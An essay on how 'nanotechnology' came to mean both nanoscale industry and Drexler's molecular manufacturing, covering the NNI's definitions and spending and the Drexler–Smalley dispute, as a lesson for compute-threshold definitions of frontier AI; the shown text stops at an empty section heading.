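# Defining nanotechnology and defining frontier AI: what the split between nanoscale industry and molecular manufacturing teaches

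## Two meanings of "nanotechnology" and what a definition does

The word "nanotechnology" refers to two quite different things. Most governments and companies use it for nanoscale technology, meaning materials and devices with features of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, such as the particles in some sunscreens or the transistors on a computer chip. In the 1980s the American engineer Eric Drexler popularised the word for a technology that nobody has yet built, in which programmable molecular machines would assemble products with atomic precision. His proposal is now usually called molecular manufacturing. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, attributed much of the public confusion about the subject to scientists and engineers who used one word for both.

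Legislators now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI). Several laws single out "frontier" models, roughly the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, by setting a threshold for computation. The history of the word "nanotechnology" is useful evidence on whether such a threshold can keep its meaning, though that history is messier than the usual account, in which governments took a visionary's word and removed its meaning.

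### The word before Drexler

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. According to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded in 1986, that is the length of two to twenty atoms in a row, depending on the element. Keiper calculated that if a nanometre were as long as a person's nose, a red blood cell would be the size of the Empire State Building.

Histories of the field usually begin with a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave after a dinner at the California Institute of Technology in December 1959. In the printed version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), he imagined an operator working mechanical hands a quarter of normal size. Those hands would make tools and hands a quarter of their own size, and so on, until a billion tiny lathes together used less than 2 per cent of the material in one full-sized lathe. He also asked what would happen if people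 could arrange atoms one by one, and saw nothing in physics to forbid it. Much of the rest of the talk was about denser data storage, smaller circuits and better microscopes.

Both camps have claimed Feynman's talk. President Clinton quoted its line about arranging atoms in January 2000, when he announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the US federal research programme. Drexler has presented molecular manufacturing as the core of Feynman's vision. The talk itself seems to have had little influence. In *Apostolic Succession*, Toumey (2005) found seven citations of it in the scientific literature of the 1960s and 1970s. He also wrote to the inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope, the instrument with which researchers first moved single atoms, who told him that Feynman had not influenced them.

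Feynman never used the word "nanotechnology" in the talk. Norio Taniguchi, of the Tokyo University of Science, coined it in a conference paper, *On the Basic Concept of 'Nano-Technology'* (1974). The term was ambiguous from the start. One part of his definition, which the International Institute for Nanotechnology quotes, concerns production technology with a precision of about 1 nanometre. Another part, which the Foresight Institute quotes, concerns separating, joining and deforming materials "by one atom or one molecule". Taniguchi was writing about semiconductor processing, so he was describing an existing industry and the limit it was heading towards.

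### Drexler's proposal

Feynman had proposed starting with workshop-sized machines and using them to build smaller ones. Drexler (1981), then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in *Molecular engineering* to start with molecules, using the machinery of living cells. Cells already contain protein motors and pumps, and the ribosome is in effect a programmable factory that builds proteins from instructions copied from DNA. Engineers would learn to design proteins that fold into predictable shapes. Drexler thought this would be easier than predicting how natural proteins fold, because a designer can choose proteins that fold predictably. Engineers would combine these proteins into machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions while bonds form. They would then use those machines to build a second generation from tougher materials, able to work in a near-vacuum or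 at extreme temperatures.

Drexler's later popular book, *Engines Of Creation* (1986), gave the idea its famous name, "nanotechnology", which it treated as a synonym for "molecular technology". The book contrasted molecular technology, which would handle atoms individually, with "bulk technology", which handles them in large numbers. This definition depends on how a manufacturer controls matter, and size is relevant only because molecules are small. Flint axes and silicon chips therefore both count as bulk technology.

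The book centres on the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that would position reactive molecules to build structures, including copies of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's description of a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring in molecules, a device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, and the arm moves each molecule to where it should bond. The machine might contain a million atoms and place about a million atoms a second.

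That rate is fast for a chemical machine but far too slow for one assembler to manufacture large objects. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so a single assembler would need 5 × 10^19 seconds, more than a trillion years, to build a one-kilogram object. Finishing in an hour would take about 10^16 assemblers working together. Nobody could make that many one at a time, so the assemblers would have to copy themselves. Drexler allowed a billion atoms for a complete replicator, including its tape, reader and computer. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. The population would then double every 1,000 seconds, exceeding 68 billion after ten hours and reaching 10^16 after about fifteen. The same arithmetic underlies grey goo, the scenario in which self-replicating machines escape control and consume the living world.

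*Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992) presented the case to technical readers and analysed mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical devices to guide molecular reactions. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy compiled a list of the capabilities Drexler proposed, which include placing reactive molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre and assembling one-kilogram objects in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). Freitas and Merkle describe a factory design in which assemblers make small blocks and pass them to larger machines, which join them into bigger blocks, and so on up to the finished product.

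Later work moved away from free-floating replicators. A 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix emphasised the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic self-replicating machines, according to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. One factory could still make another, so the number of factories could still grow exponentially. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether any of this is feasible.

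### A shared length scale and little else

Sunscreen manufacturers turn a mineral such as zinc oxide into particles some tens of nanometres across, because at that size it still absorbs ultraviolet light but no longer looks white on the skin. On Keiper's account, most commercial nanotechnology in 2003 was like this, with firms making tiny particles and then looking for uses for them in paints, cosmetics, stain-repellent clothing and tennis equipment. Unlike an assembler, the particles follow no program and build nothing. In Drexler's terms sunscreen is bulk technology, since nobody controls where any particular atom ends up. It raises safety questions for toxicologists, such as whether the particles get through skin or into lungs and what they do there, while an assembler would raise questions about weapons, economic upheaval and runaway copying.

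The two meanings share a range of lengths, but only loosely. If its atoms were packed as closely as those in diamond, a million-atom assembler would be a cube about 18 nanometres on a side. At the same density, Drexler's billion-atom replicator would measure about 180 nanometres, too big for a rule that counted only whole objects under 100 nanometres. Yet Renaissance glazes would qualify because, as Keiper points out, their iridescence comes from nanoparticles.

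In 2003 Drexler complained to *Wired News* that "nanotechnology" had become almost meaningless if it covered research on waterproof fabric coatings. He seems right that such a broad term is less useful, but his complaint is weaker as a claim to own the word, because Taniguchi had applied it to precision in semiconductor production twelve years before *Engines of Creation* came out.

### What people use definitions for

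A word with two meanings does more harm in some uses than in others. Officials use definitions to decide who gets funding and who has legal duties, and definitions also influence what researchers study.

A loose definition is often tolerable for funding research. An agency may want chemists, physicists and biologists all to apply, and its reviewers can still turn down a weak proposal. Legal duties need a more precise definition, because a company has to know whether a duty applies before it sells a product or trains a model. Researchers can also neglect a subject that a definition covers. Open Philanthropy read the NNI's definition as broad enough to include molecular manufacturing, and the 2015 federal budget gave the initiative more than $1.5 billion. Yet Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort on molecular manufacturing, and heard that little of the academic work on the ethics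 of nanotechnology dealt with it.

Funding and regulatory definitions also create opposite incentives, because people want to be included in the first and excluded from the second. Keiper reported that some companies whose work had no connection with nanotechnology had put "nano" in their names in the hope of attracting gullible investors, and he thought the prospect of regulation was most likely to dampen the boom. A firm might well describe a powder as nanotechnology in a grant application and as an ordinary chemical in a safety filing, without quite lying in either. I would expect these incentives to create pressure to widen definitions that bring money and narrow those that impose obligations. Lessons from the NNI, which funds research, may therefore not apply directly to AI laws, which impose obligations.

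Most workable definitions of either sort rest on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what a rule is really about. A proxy can cover too much or too little. Feynman offered $1,000 for a working electric motor no more than 1/64 of an inch on a side, provided he could word the offer without getting into "a mess of arguments about definitions". In 1960 he paid the prize to William McLellan, an engineer who had built the motor by hand with fine but conventional tools. The motor was small enough, but it involved none of the new manufacturing methods that Feynman had hoped to encourage. His terms were over-inclusive, because they covered something he had not meant them to cover. A definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out something it was meant to cover, as a 100-nanometre limit on whole objects would leave out Drexler's replicator.

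### How definitions drift

A definition can also start out well and go wrong later. Definition drift is a change over time in what a definition covers, and it can happen in three ways. People may change the words, as when a bus company raises the age for its senior fare from 60 to 65. They may keep the words but apply them more loosely, as when a restaurant's sign still says "jacket required" but the staff have begun to let in cardigans. Or the words and the way people apply them may stay the same while the world changes. A tax on houses worth more than a million pounds, intended for mansions, will apply to ordinary terraced houses after enough years of rising prices.

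These changes leave different evidence. A rewording leaves a dated text that anyone can look up. Loose application shows only in what was accepted under the definition, such as the grants an agency funded. When the technology changes but the wording doesn't, both the text and the practice may look faithful, and somebody has to notice that the proxy no longer tracks what it stood for. The complaint that "nanotechnology" drifted could refer to any of these changes. It could also mean only that a word well known in one sense became better known in another, which can happen without a change in any official definition.

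### Training compute

In AI law the usual proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled; the speed of a chip, in operations per second, is a separate quantity. For pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text, engineers use a simple approximation:

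C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many, or 4. Training a model with one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26 FLOP.

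The rule leaves out fine-tuning and other later training. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only those in use. There is also no agreed standard for which operations to count, so two careful people can get different totals for the same model.

Lawmakers use such a number as a proxy because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before training, and regulators can verify it afterwards. Training at the largest scale also costs millions of dollars, so a law whose duties apply only above a high compute threshold spares universities and small firms.

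A fixed compute threshold is weak because the technology keeps changing. As computation gets cheaper, more developers can reach the threshold, and better algorithms let them get the same capability from fewer operations. The threshold can then both include models that are no longer remarkable and miss dangerous ones that took less compute to train.

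## The National Nanotechnology Initiative's definition and what came to count under it

The NNI's definition of nanotechnology also depends on a number, 100 nanometres, which officials have kept while much else about the programme changed. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026), which serves as the programme's annual report, gives the current definition: "the understanding and control of matter at the nanoscale", at dimensions of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications".

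### Size, novelty and control

Mihail Roco wrote in *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2007) that size alone cannot define nanotechnology, because everything in nature and everything people make has some structure at the nanoscale. Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), proposed the initiative at a White House meeting in March 1999 and later chaired the committee that ran it.

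The phrase about unique phenomena is meant to narrow the definition further. A material has to behave differently because of its size, for example by changing colour or becoming more reactive as its particles get smaller. The definition sets no threshold for this difference, so whoever applies it has to judge whether the difference is large enough.

The word "control" excludes nanoscale structures made by accident. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, a history of how the NNI won its funding, described the Lycurgus Cup, a fourth-century glass vessel in the British Museum. Nanometre-sized particles of a gold–silver alloy give the cup its unusual optical properties. The cup meets the definition's other requirements, since the particles are small enough and give the glass a property it would not otherwise have. It fails on control because the particles are scattered haphazardly and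 the glassmakers cannot have known they were there.

What counts as nanotechnology therefore depends heavily on how much control is enough, which the current wording leaves open. An assembler, which would put each molecule in a chosen place, qualifies. So does a chemical company that can reliably make particles averaging 30 nanometres across, though it controls matter at the nanoscale in a much weaker sense.

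### How the wording changed

An earlier version of the definition was stricter. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the first of the regular outside reviews Congress had ordered, reproduced the definition that was on the NNI's website in March 2006. Besides size and novelty, that version listed an ability for "atomic-scale control or manipulation". McCray had reported nearly the same text a year before. The current definition mentions only control at the nanoscale, which can be far coarser. A diamond cube 100 nanometres on a side contains about 176 million atoms, and a manufacturer could control its size and shape without controlling where any individual atom went.

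So the text changed in the part that came closest to Drexler's meaning. Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, presented the current sentence as the definition proposed in 1999, which would mean that it had never changed. That is hard to reconcile with the 2006 website or with his own 2007 chapter, which defines nanotechnology as the ability to manipulate matter "at the level of individual atoms and molecules" as well as in clusters of molecules. More likely, several wordings were in use at once and the least demanding outlasted the others.

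The version in the 2007 chapter also has an odd range, about 0.1 to 100 nanometres. Most atoms are a few tenths of a nanometre across, so a lower limit of 0.1 includes single atoms and therefore all of chemistry, while a limit of 1 excludes single atoms and the smallest molecules. The 0.1 looks like loose drafting rather than a range the NNI later narrowed, since the NNI's website already gave 1 nanometre in 2006, and elsewhere in the same chapter Roco placed the range between a single atom or molecule and about 100 nanometres. Sargent (2010), writing for Congress's research service, was looser still, telling members in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* that the term covered "submicron materials", which would allow anything up to 1,000 nanometres.

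Dropping the requirement for atomic-scale control from the definition probably made little difference to what agencies funded, because they do not seem to have enforced it. Roco counted about 4,000 projects in the programme's first five years, and about 400 projects in 2005 that dealt with molecular assembly, nanoscale devices and systems, or the manipulation of individual atoms. Even that category is broader than atomic-scale control. The later wording describes the programme more accurately than the earlier one.

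### Chips, trousers and photographic film

In 2003 Intel announced that it could make chips at 65 nanometres. The journalist Howard Lovy asked Drexler whether they were nanotechnology, and Drexler said they were. Lovy, who had taken him for a purist, wrote on the Foresight Institute's news site that the answer surprised him. Drexler explained that people sometimes thought he was objecting to the new usage, when his point was that "we need to understand that it's being used in a new way". This is milder than his complaint about waterproof coatings in the same year, and suggests that he minded the confusion between the two meanings more than the new meaning itself.

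A 65-nanometre transistor meets the size limit, and its makers control where its parts go, though not where each atom goes. It is less clear that it meets the novelty requirement, because a transistor can shrink a long way and still work on much the same principles as a larger one. Roco estimated in 2023 that chips with features under 100 nanometres earned about 60 per cent of the semiconductor industry's revenue in 2010, but that chips with "nanoscale behavior" earned only about 30 per cent. Applying the novelty requirement would therefore have halved the semiconductor revenue counted as nanotechnology that year. His estimates for 2020 were 80 to 90 per cent and 70 to 80 per cent, so the choice of measure mattered much less by then.

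Chips came to count as nanotechnology without a change in the NNI's definition. Chip makers had been shrinking the features on their chips for decades, for their own reasons, and eventually got them below 100 nanometres. In a note to his 2007 comparison of government research spending, Roco explained that the NNI's definition did not include microelectronics. In 2023 he counted most of the chip industry's revenue as nanotechnology, and by 2026 the National Science and Technology Council had written that semiconductor technologies "have long been at the nanoscale". The comparison between Roco's two counts is imperfect, because the first covered research grants and the second covered sales. Still, this is the best example in the NNI's history of a change in technology widening what the definition covered.

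McCray named stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics as the main commercial products of nanoscale research by 2005. If liquid rolls off a fabric because of tiny structures on its fibres, their size gives the fabric a new property. A manufacturer who can produce the same finish every time has some control, though nobody places the atoms. The trousers count as nanotechnology under the present definition, but should not have under the one on the website in 2006.

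Photographic film is harder to classify. Light creates tiny clusters of silver atoms inside crystals of a silver salt, and those clusters determine which crystals turn dark in the developer. The clusters are small enough and have a remarkable effect, but the crystals themselves are often larger than 100 nanometres. Film makers also worked out many of their recipes by trial and error, long before anyone could see what happened at that scale. A generous reading of "control" would include photography, but it would also make the field well over a century old and leave it unclear what the government was starting in 2000.

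### What the agencies spent

As the National Research Council explained, the NNI coordinates federal agencies, each of which funds projects that serve its own mission. The NNI does not fund research itself. The agencies report how much they spent on nanotechnology, so any NNI total depends on both how much research took place and how much of it officials chose to call nanotechnology.

By Roco's count, federal agencies spent $116 million on nanotechnology in 1997 and $270 million in 2000, the last year before the initiative began. The first NNI budget, for fiscal year 2001, was $464 million, or $489 million including money that Congress had directed to particular projects. Physics Today gave the 2004 budget as $961 million, and Roco later put actual spending that year at $989 million. Spending more than doubled in the three years before the initiative and more than tripled in the next four.

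Growth was slower after that. The request for 2017 was still only about $1.4 billion, according to the National Academies' *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2016). The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* then announced a record request of $2.2 billion. For 2026 the request fell by about a third, to $1.45 billion. That fall is weak evidence about nanotechnology in particular, because in the same budget the administration proposed to cut the NSF, one of the programme's main funders, by 56.9 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. These figures are requests, and Congress decides what agencies receive.

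The National Institutes of Health also came to account for more of the budget. In 2000 it received $32 million of the $270 million, or about 12 per cent. Its share of the 2025 request was over $900 million, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *NNCO Releases NNI Supplement to President Biden’s 2025 Budget*, a law firm's summary. That is about 41 per cent. Some of this growth surely reflects new medicine. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which Roco counts as nanotechnology, enter cells inside fatty particles roughly 100 nanometres across. But proteins and many viruses are nanoscale too, so the size limit excludes even less in biology than elsewhere. The National Research Council noted in 2006 that the health institutes had already needed to clarify the definition for their own use, because so much biomedical research involves submicron features. Budget totals cannot show how much of the later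 increase came from new work and how much from applying the definition generously.

The programme is still running, although the funding authorisations in the 2003 statute that put it into law ended with the 2008 fiscal year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, Congress did not enact the bills introduced over the next several years to renew them, but many of the statute's other provisions have no expiry date. The National Academies' *Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2025) recommended that Congress reauthorise the programme as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and direct it towards renewing and expanding shared laboratories and instruments.

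In April 2026 the National Science and Technology Council reported that the recommendations were under consideration and that 20 departments, agencies and commissions were taking part in the programme. The proposed change would alter the programme's purpose but keep its initials. A programme that runs microscopes and clean rooms for people in many fields has less need to decide which researchers are doing nanotechnology.

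### Was it relabelling?

In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) counted scientific papers with "nano" in the title. There were 200 to 400 a year between 1985 and 1990, but the number jumped from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991 and reached 23,015 by 2003. NSF grants with "nano" in the title rose from a few tens a year to almost 600 over roughly the same period. Scientists are often suspected of having added "nano" to work they were already doing, and Bennett and Sarewitz thought this almost certainly explained part of the growth.

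Bennett and Sarewitz attributed the jump in 1991 to the growing interest of federal funders, but that explanation seems weak. The NSF's first programme on nanoparticles began that year with only a few million dollars, and its grant-holders would hardly have had time to publish. A change in what the database indexed could also have produced the jump. The longer rise is better evidence that the word was spreading, but it began a decade before the NNI and has at least two causes. New instruments were also allowing researchers to do new things at this scale, as Bennett and Sarewitz pointed out. Separating new work from renamed work would require comparing the research itself before and after the label appeared, not just counting titles.

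Some advocates openly wanted the NNI to support existing sciences, which was a kind of relabelling. According to McCray, Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who also argued that assemblers were impossible, told senators in April 2000 that physics and chemistry were at the core of nanotechnology, so a vote for the NNI was in effect a vote for basic research. Budgets for physics, chemistry and engineering had stagnated during the 1990s, and on McCray's account the initiative gave those fields a chance to recover lost ground.

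Agencies, by contrast, had a reason to underreport their nanotechnology work. They fund the office that coordinates the NNI in proportion to the nanotechnology spending they report, so an agency can save a little money by leaving a project out. The National Academies observed in 2016 that this discourages agencies from reporting borderline projects. The National Research Council had already noted in 2006 that the official total left out nanotechnology research at some agencies. Since scientists applying for grants could still gain by calling their projects nanotechnology, the NNI totals may be too high in some places and too low in others, and it isn't obvious which error is larger.

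Roco reported in 2023 that the number of nanotechnology papers grew about 11.5-fold between 2000 and 2020, and that international patent applications in the field grew by about 19 per cent a year, against 3.4 per cent for all fields. He obtained these figures by searching databases for keywords, and he reported that searches done after 2021 used a slightly updated list. Among papers by American authors, the most frequent topic was the one identified by searching for words beginning with "quantum", with quantum dots counted separately. A search that broad could easily include work on quantum computing that has no special connection with the range from 1 to 100 nanometres. In bibliometrics the keyword list is the working definition, so updating the list changes what counts as nanotechnology even if the official definition stays the same.

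### Drexler's account and Roco's

In his own explanation, published in 2004, Drexler argued that a much broader definition of nanotechnology had let specialists in many fields attach the glamour of Feynman's ideas to unrelated research. In his account, these specialists formed a coalition to seek funding, then began to fear that public worry about dangerous nanomachines would put the money at risk. The coalition's leaders then tried to narrow the definition to exclude the idea that had made the word famous.

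There is good evidence for part of this. In 1998 Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could change their properties or repair themselves. McCray traced those ideas directly to Drexler's writings. The government's 1999 brochure for the public was titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, which describes *Engines of Creation* better than it describes stain-resistant trousers. Roco, meanwhile, had set out to remove what he regarded as exaggerated claims from the subject. In his 2007 history he listed "pseudoscientific" claims and grey goo among the sources of scepticism that the NNI's founders had to overcome.

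The motive is harder to establish. Bennett and Sarewitz suggested one, though they admitted they were speculating. If self-replicating machines could escape control, there would be a strong case for giving up some lines of research. In their account, scientists found that unthinkable and so had to conclude that such machines were impossible. This may be true of some people, but it has no bearing on whether the machines are possible, and a chemist could doubt assemblers for purely chemical reasons.

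Drexler had a weaker case when he treated the broad meaning as a corruption of the narrow one. Taniguchi had used the word before him, and the nanoparticle programme that Roco started at the NSF in 1991 grew out of Roco's own earlier research on particles. The NNI's founders borrowed Drexler's promises more clearly than his subject. The initiative covered materials, electronics and medicine from its first budget, so it does not appear to have begun as a molecular manufacturing programme that its founders later let widen.

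Roco and his colleagues chose that breadth deliberately. The first plan, in 1998, was to put the government's nanotechnology working group under its existing committee work on materials. Roco pressed for a group that would cut across subjects, and he later called getting it an important victory. He reasoned that physicists, chemists, biologists and engineers were all encountering the same phenomena at the same scale, and that a common name would lead them to share tools and ideas. He cited a 2004 review of the NSF's work by an outside committee, which credited the investment with creating a research community and a strong interdisciplinary culture. The National Research Council found, for example, that when one part of the NSF ran out of money for a good nanotechnology proposal, it now often passed the proposal to another.

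Breadth also helped politically. McCray contrasted the NNI with the Superconducting Super Collider, a cancelled particle accelerator in Texas, which critics attacked for benefiting a small group of researchers and one state. Nanotechnology money could go to almost any university in the country. McCray suggested that the flexible meaning of "nanotechnology" was one of the word's rhetorical strengths. The NNI probably would not have attracted such wide support if it had funded only work towards assemblers.

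Roco's economic evidence is less persuasive than his evidence about collaboration. He estimated that worldwide revenue from products that depend on nanotechnology to be competitive rose from about $30 billion in 2000 to $335 billion in 2010 and $3 trillion in 2020. These figures depend on what counts as nanotechnology. Chips with features under 100 nanometres earned about $90 billion in 2010. If his total for that year includes all of them, they make up more than a quarter of it. But the industry would have kept shrinking its transistors whether or not anyone called the result nanotechnology. His estimate of 6 million nanotechnology workers in 2020 is not independent evidence, because he obtained it by dividing revenue by about $500,000 per worker.

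Both accounts can be largely right, because Drexler and Roco described the same coalition and disagreed mainly about whether it was good. The breadth seems to have helped the governance of nanoscale technology as well as research, by bringing toxicologists and regulators into a programme run largely by agencies that fund science. The agencies planned to spend $82 million of their roughly $1.05 billion for 2006 on "societal dimensions", a category that included research on health and environmental risks.

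Molecular manufacturing did worse, although the definition was broad enough to include it. An article in The New Atlantis reported some years later that no federal nanotechnology money had gone to the kind of research Drexler proposed. None of the seven categories in the agencies' 2006 spending plans was for molecular manufacturing, and no agency was responsible for determining whether it was feasible or dangerous.

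## The Drexler–Smalley dispute over whether molecular manufacturing is possible

The best-known argument about whether molecular manufacturing could work was between Drexler and Smalley, who carried it out in magazines and open letters. Smalley worked at Rice University and had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that the book had started his own journey in nanotechnology.

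### Testimony, alarm and grey goo

In 1999 Smalley sounded much like Drexler. He told a House subcommittee that June that people would soon be able to build things "atom by atom" (Lok 2013, *Nanotechnology*). Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who shared Drexler's goals, testified at the same hearing. According to AIP's *White House and Congress Show Support for Nanotechnology* (1999), Merkle compared the effort needed with developing nuclear weapons or lunar rockets, and listed self-replicating systems among the subjects that needed research. A member of Congress could easily have thought the two witnesses wanted the same thing.

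Smalley probably already had doubts by November 1997. In a Los Angeles Times interview that month, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a scientist who was apparently Smalley gave "fat fingers and sticky fingers" as the two obstacles to a universal assembler.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised the alarm in a *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines were more dangerous than earlier weapons because they could copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials or large facilities. Joy thought the breakthrough needed to build assemblers would quite likely come within 20 years. He wanted people to give up research on the most dangerous technologies, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

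His timetable had a weak basis. Physicists had convinced him that assemblers might never work, but he changed his mind in 1999 when he heard that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Such circuits are nanoscale technology, and are evidence that very small components can work, but not that a machine can build things by positioning molecules. The inference may have looked safer than it was because both are called nanotechnology.

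Joy repeated a warning from *Engines of Creation* that tough replicators could reduce the living world to dust in days. Robert Freitas, then at Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers, examined how fast this could happen in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas 2000). He estimated that the simplest self-contained assembler would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. Starting from one machine, the population would have to double about 109 times to use up all the carbon in living things, which would take about three hours at that rate. Freitas's own figure was closer to two hours because he assumed that each new part could start work before the whole copy was finished.

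The time needed to spread and a shortage of sulphur would slow the replicators down. They would need about a month to cover the Earth if they drifted on the wind from a single site, although an attacker who released them at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes. Existing designs called for more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

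Heat is a harder limit to avoid. Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate that ordinary designs would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. With 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter to convert, the last doubling would release up to 5 × 10^23 joules. Spread over 20 months, that is about 10^16 watts, or 6 per cent of the power the Earth receives from the sun, and it would warm the surface by about 4°C. If the replicators finished the last doubling in 12 days, the surface would reach the boiling point of water. Freitas concluded that anyone monitoring the climate would notice the attack early enough to respond. The 20-month figure may be too short because it covers only the last doubling. By Freitas's formula, the full period in which heat limits replication is about twice as long.

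Freitas's argument is weakest in its assumption of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler thought that a very efficient process might give off only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, in which case the last doubling could finish in about 14 hours with the same warming. Freitas replied that no known design came close, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living tissue would probably be wasteful. He also assumed that defenders would have nanotechnology as advanced as the attackers'. His paper is good evidence that grey goo would not spread instantly or be easy to build by accident, but weaker evidence that anyone could stop it.

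### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley responded to the alarm by denying that the machines were possible. He first did so in remarks for a government report on nanotechnology's effects on society. The Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* reported that he called self-replicating nanorobots "an impossible, childish fantasy". He gave his reasons in September 2001 in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*.

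Smalley began his article by calculating how self-replicating machines would multiply if each copied itself every second, a thousand times the speed assumed in *Engines of Creation*. He then argued that chemistry would prevent a machine from making even one copy.

Smalley wrote that when two molecules react, between 5 and 15 atoms near the new bond all move at once, in a space about a nanometre across. To control the reaction fully, a robot would need a separate arm for each of these atoms. But the arms are also made of atoms, and they would not all fit. A cubic nanometre of diamond holds only about 176 atoms, so 15 arms packed into that space could have no more than a dozen atoms each, leaving none for the object being built. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom bonded to an arm might not come off in the right place.

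Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that he had always meant machines that position reactive molecules, and had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms. Bonds already hold a molecule's atoms together, so the machine does not need to grip each one. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes both work without such fingers. Freitas and Merkle added that many reactions have only two partners. An experimenter can fix one to a surface and bring up the other on a single tip, as Ho and Lee had already done with a scanning tunnelling microscope.

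Drexler answered the sticky fingers problem by choosing reactions in which the transferred atoms bind more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. In one of his designs, a tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond and pushes it into a strained bond on the workpiece. Twisting the tool by 90 degrees then breaks half of the double bond, and pulling the tool away breaks the other half, leaving the carbon on the workpiece.

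These replies seem to defeat the finger objections as Smalley first stated them. The ribosome is a precise chemical machine that works, so an argument that all such machines must fail cannot be right. But the ribosome makes only proteins, and a factory would have to do far more than carry out a few reactions at a microscope tip.

Drexler also accused Smalley of inconsistency. In a second open letter that July, *Toward closure*, Drexler (2003) quoted him as promising construction "one atom at a time" in 1999, rejecting the idea in 2001 and praising it again in March 2003. Smalley was careless with the phrase, but he may not have changed his mind. Chemists routinely make molecules in which every atom has a known place, without moving any atom individually. Smalley could have wanted such products while rejecting Drexler's way of making them.

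### Enzymes, water and the range of possible chemistry

In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, published the open letter and three further letters in *Nanotechnology*, a feature introduced by Baum (2003). Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry, but asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. Above all, he asked how it could make anything useful, since he held that enzymes work only in water. He argued that living things build an enormous variety of structures but cannot make silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. An assembler that relied on enzymes would therefore share those limits, while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

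Water matters because it helps proteins fold. The oily parts of a protein chain tend to cluster together, away from the water, and this is a major reason an enzyme takes the shape it needs to work. But Smalley overstated how much enzymes depend on water. In the 1980s the chemist Alexander Klibanov had already shown that some enzymes keep working in organic solvents with very little water, though this is not evidence that an enzyme could make steel.

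Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He had mentioned them to show that chemistry does not need fingers, and Smalley had taken him to mean that assemblers would use enzymes. In the factory he described, conveyors would carry molecules to positioning devices, which would press them together in a chosen place and orientation. In a liquid, molecules collide at random, so chemists have to find reactants that join in the right place by themselves. A machine that controls where molecules meet can prevent most unwanted encounters. Only the first, protein-based generation of machines in his 1981 plan would need water.

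Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. Pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, he wrote, but most of the time it will be the wrong one. As the molecules approach, many atoms have to shift together along a particular path, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. Drexler had said that engineers could pick other reactions when one failed. Smalley replied that he had seen no convincing evidence that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

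The dispute is largely about how many reactions positional control works for. Drexler needed only enough reliable reactions to build a useful range of parts, including the parts of the factory itself, but errors had to be extremely rare. If a machine misplaced one atom in a million, each copy of a billion-atom replicator would contain about a thousand mistakes. Drexler expected error rates as low as those of digital switches, with spare parts to cover failures, and said that his analysis in *Nanosystems* had withstood a decade of scrutiny.

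The claim about scrutiny is weaker than it sounds, because few chemists had published a detailed assessment of the book. The New Atlantis went further and reported that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since the book came out. That was a fair complaint about his critics, but it doesn't show that his designs would work, since a design can go unrefuted for years because nobody has tried to build it.

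### Soft machines and stiff ones

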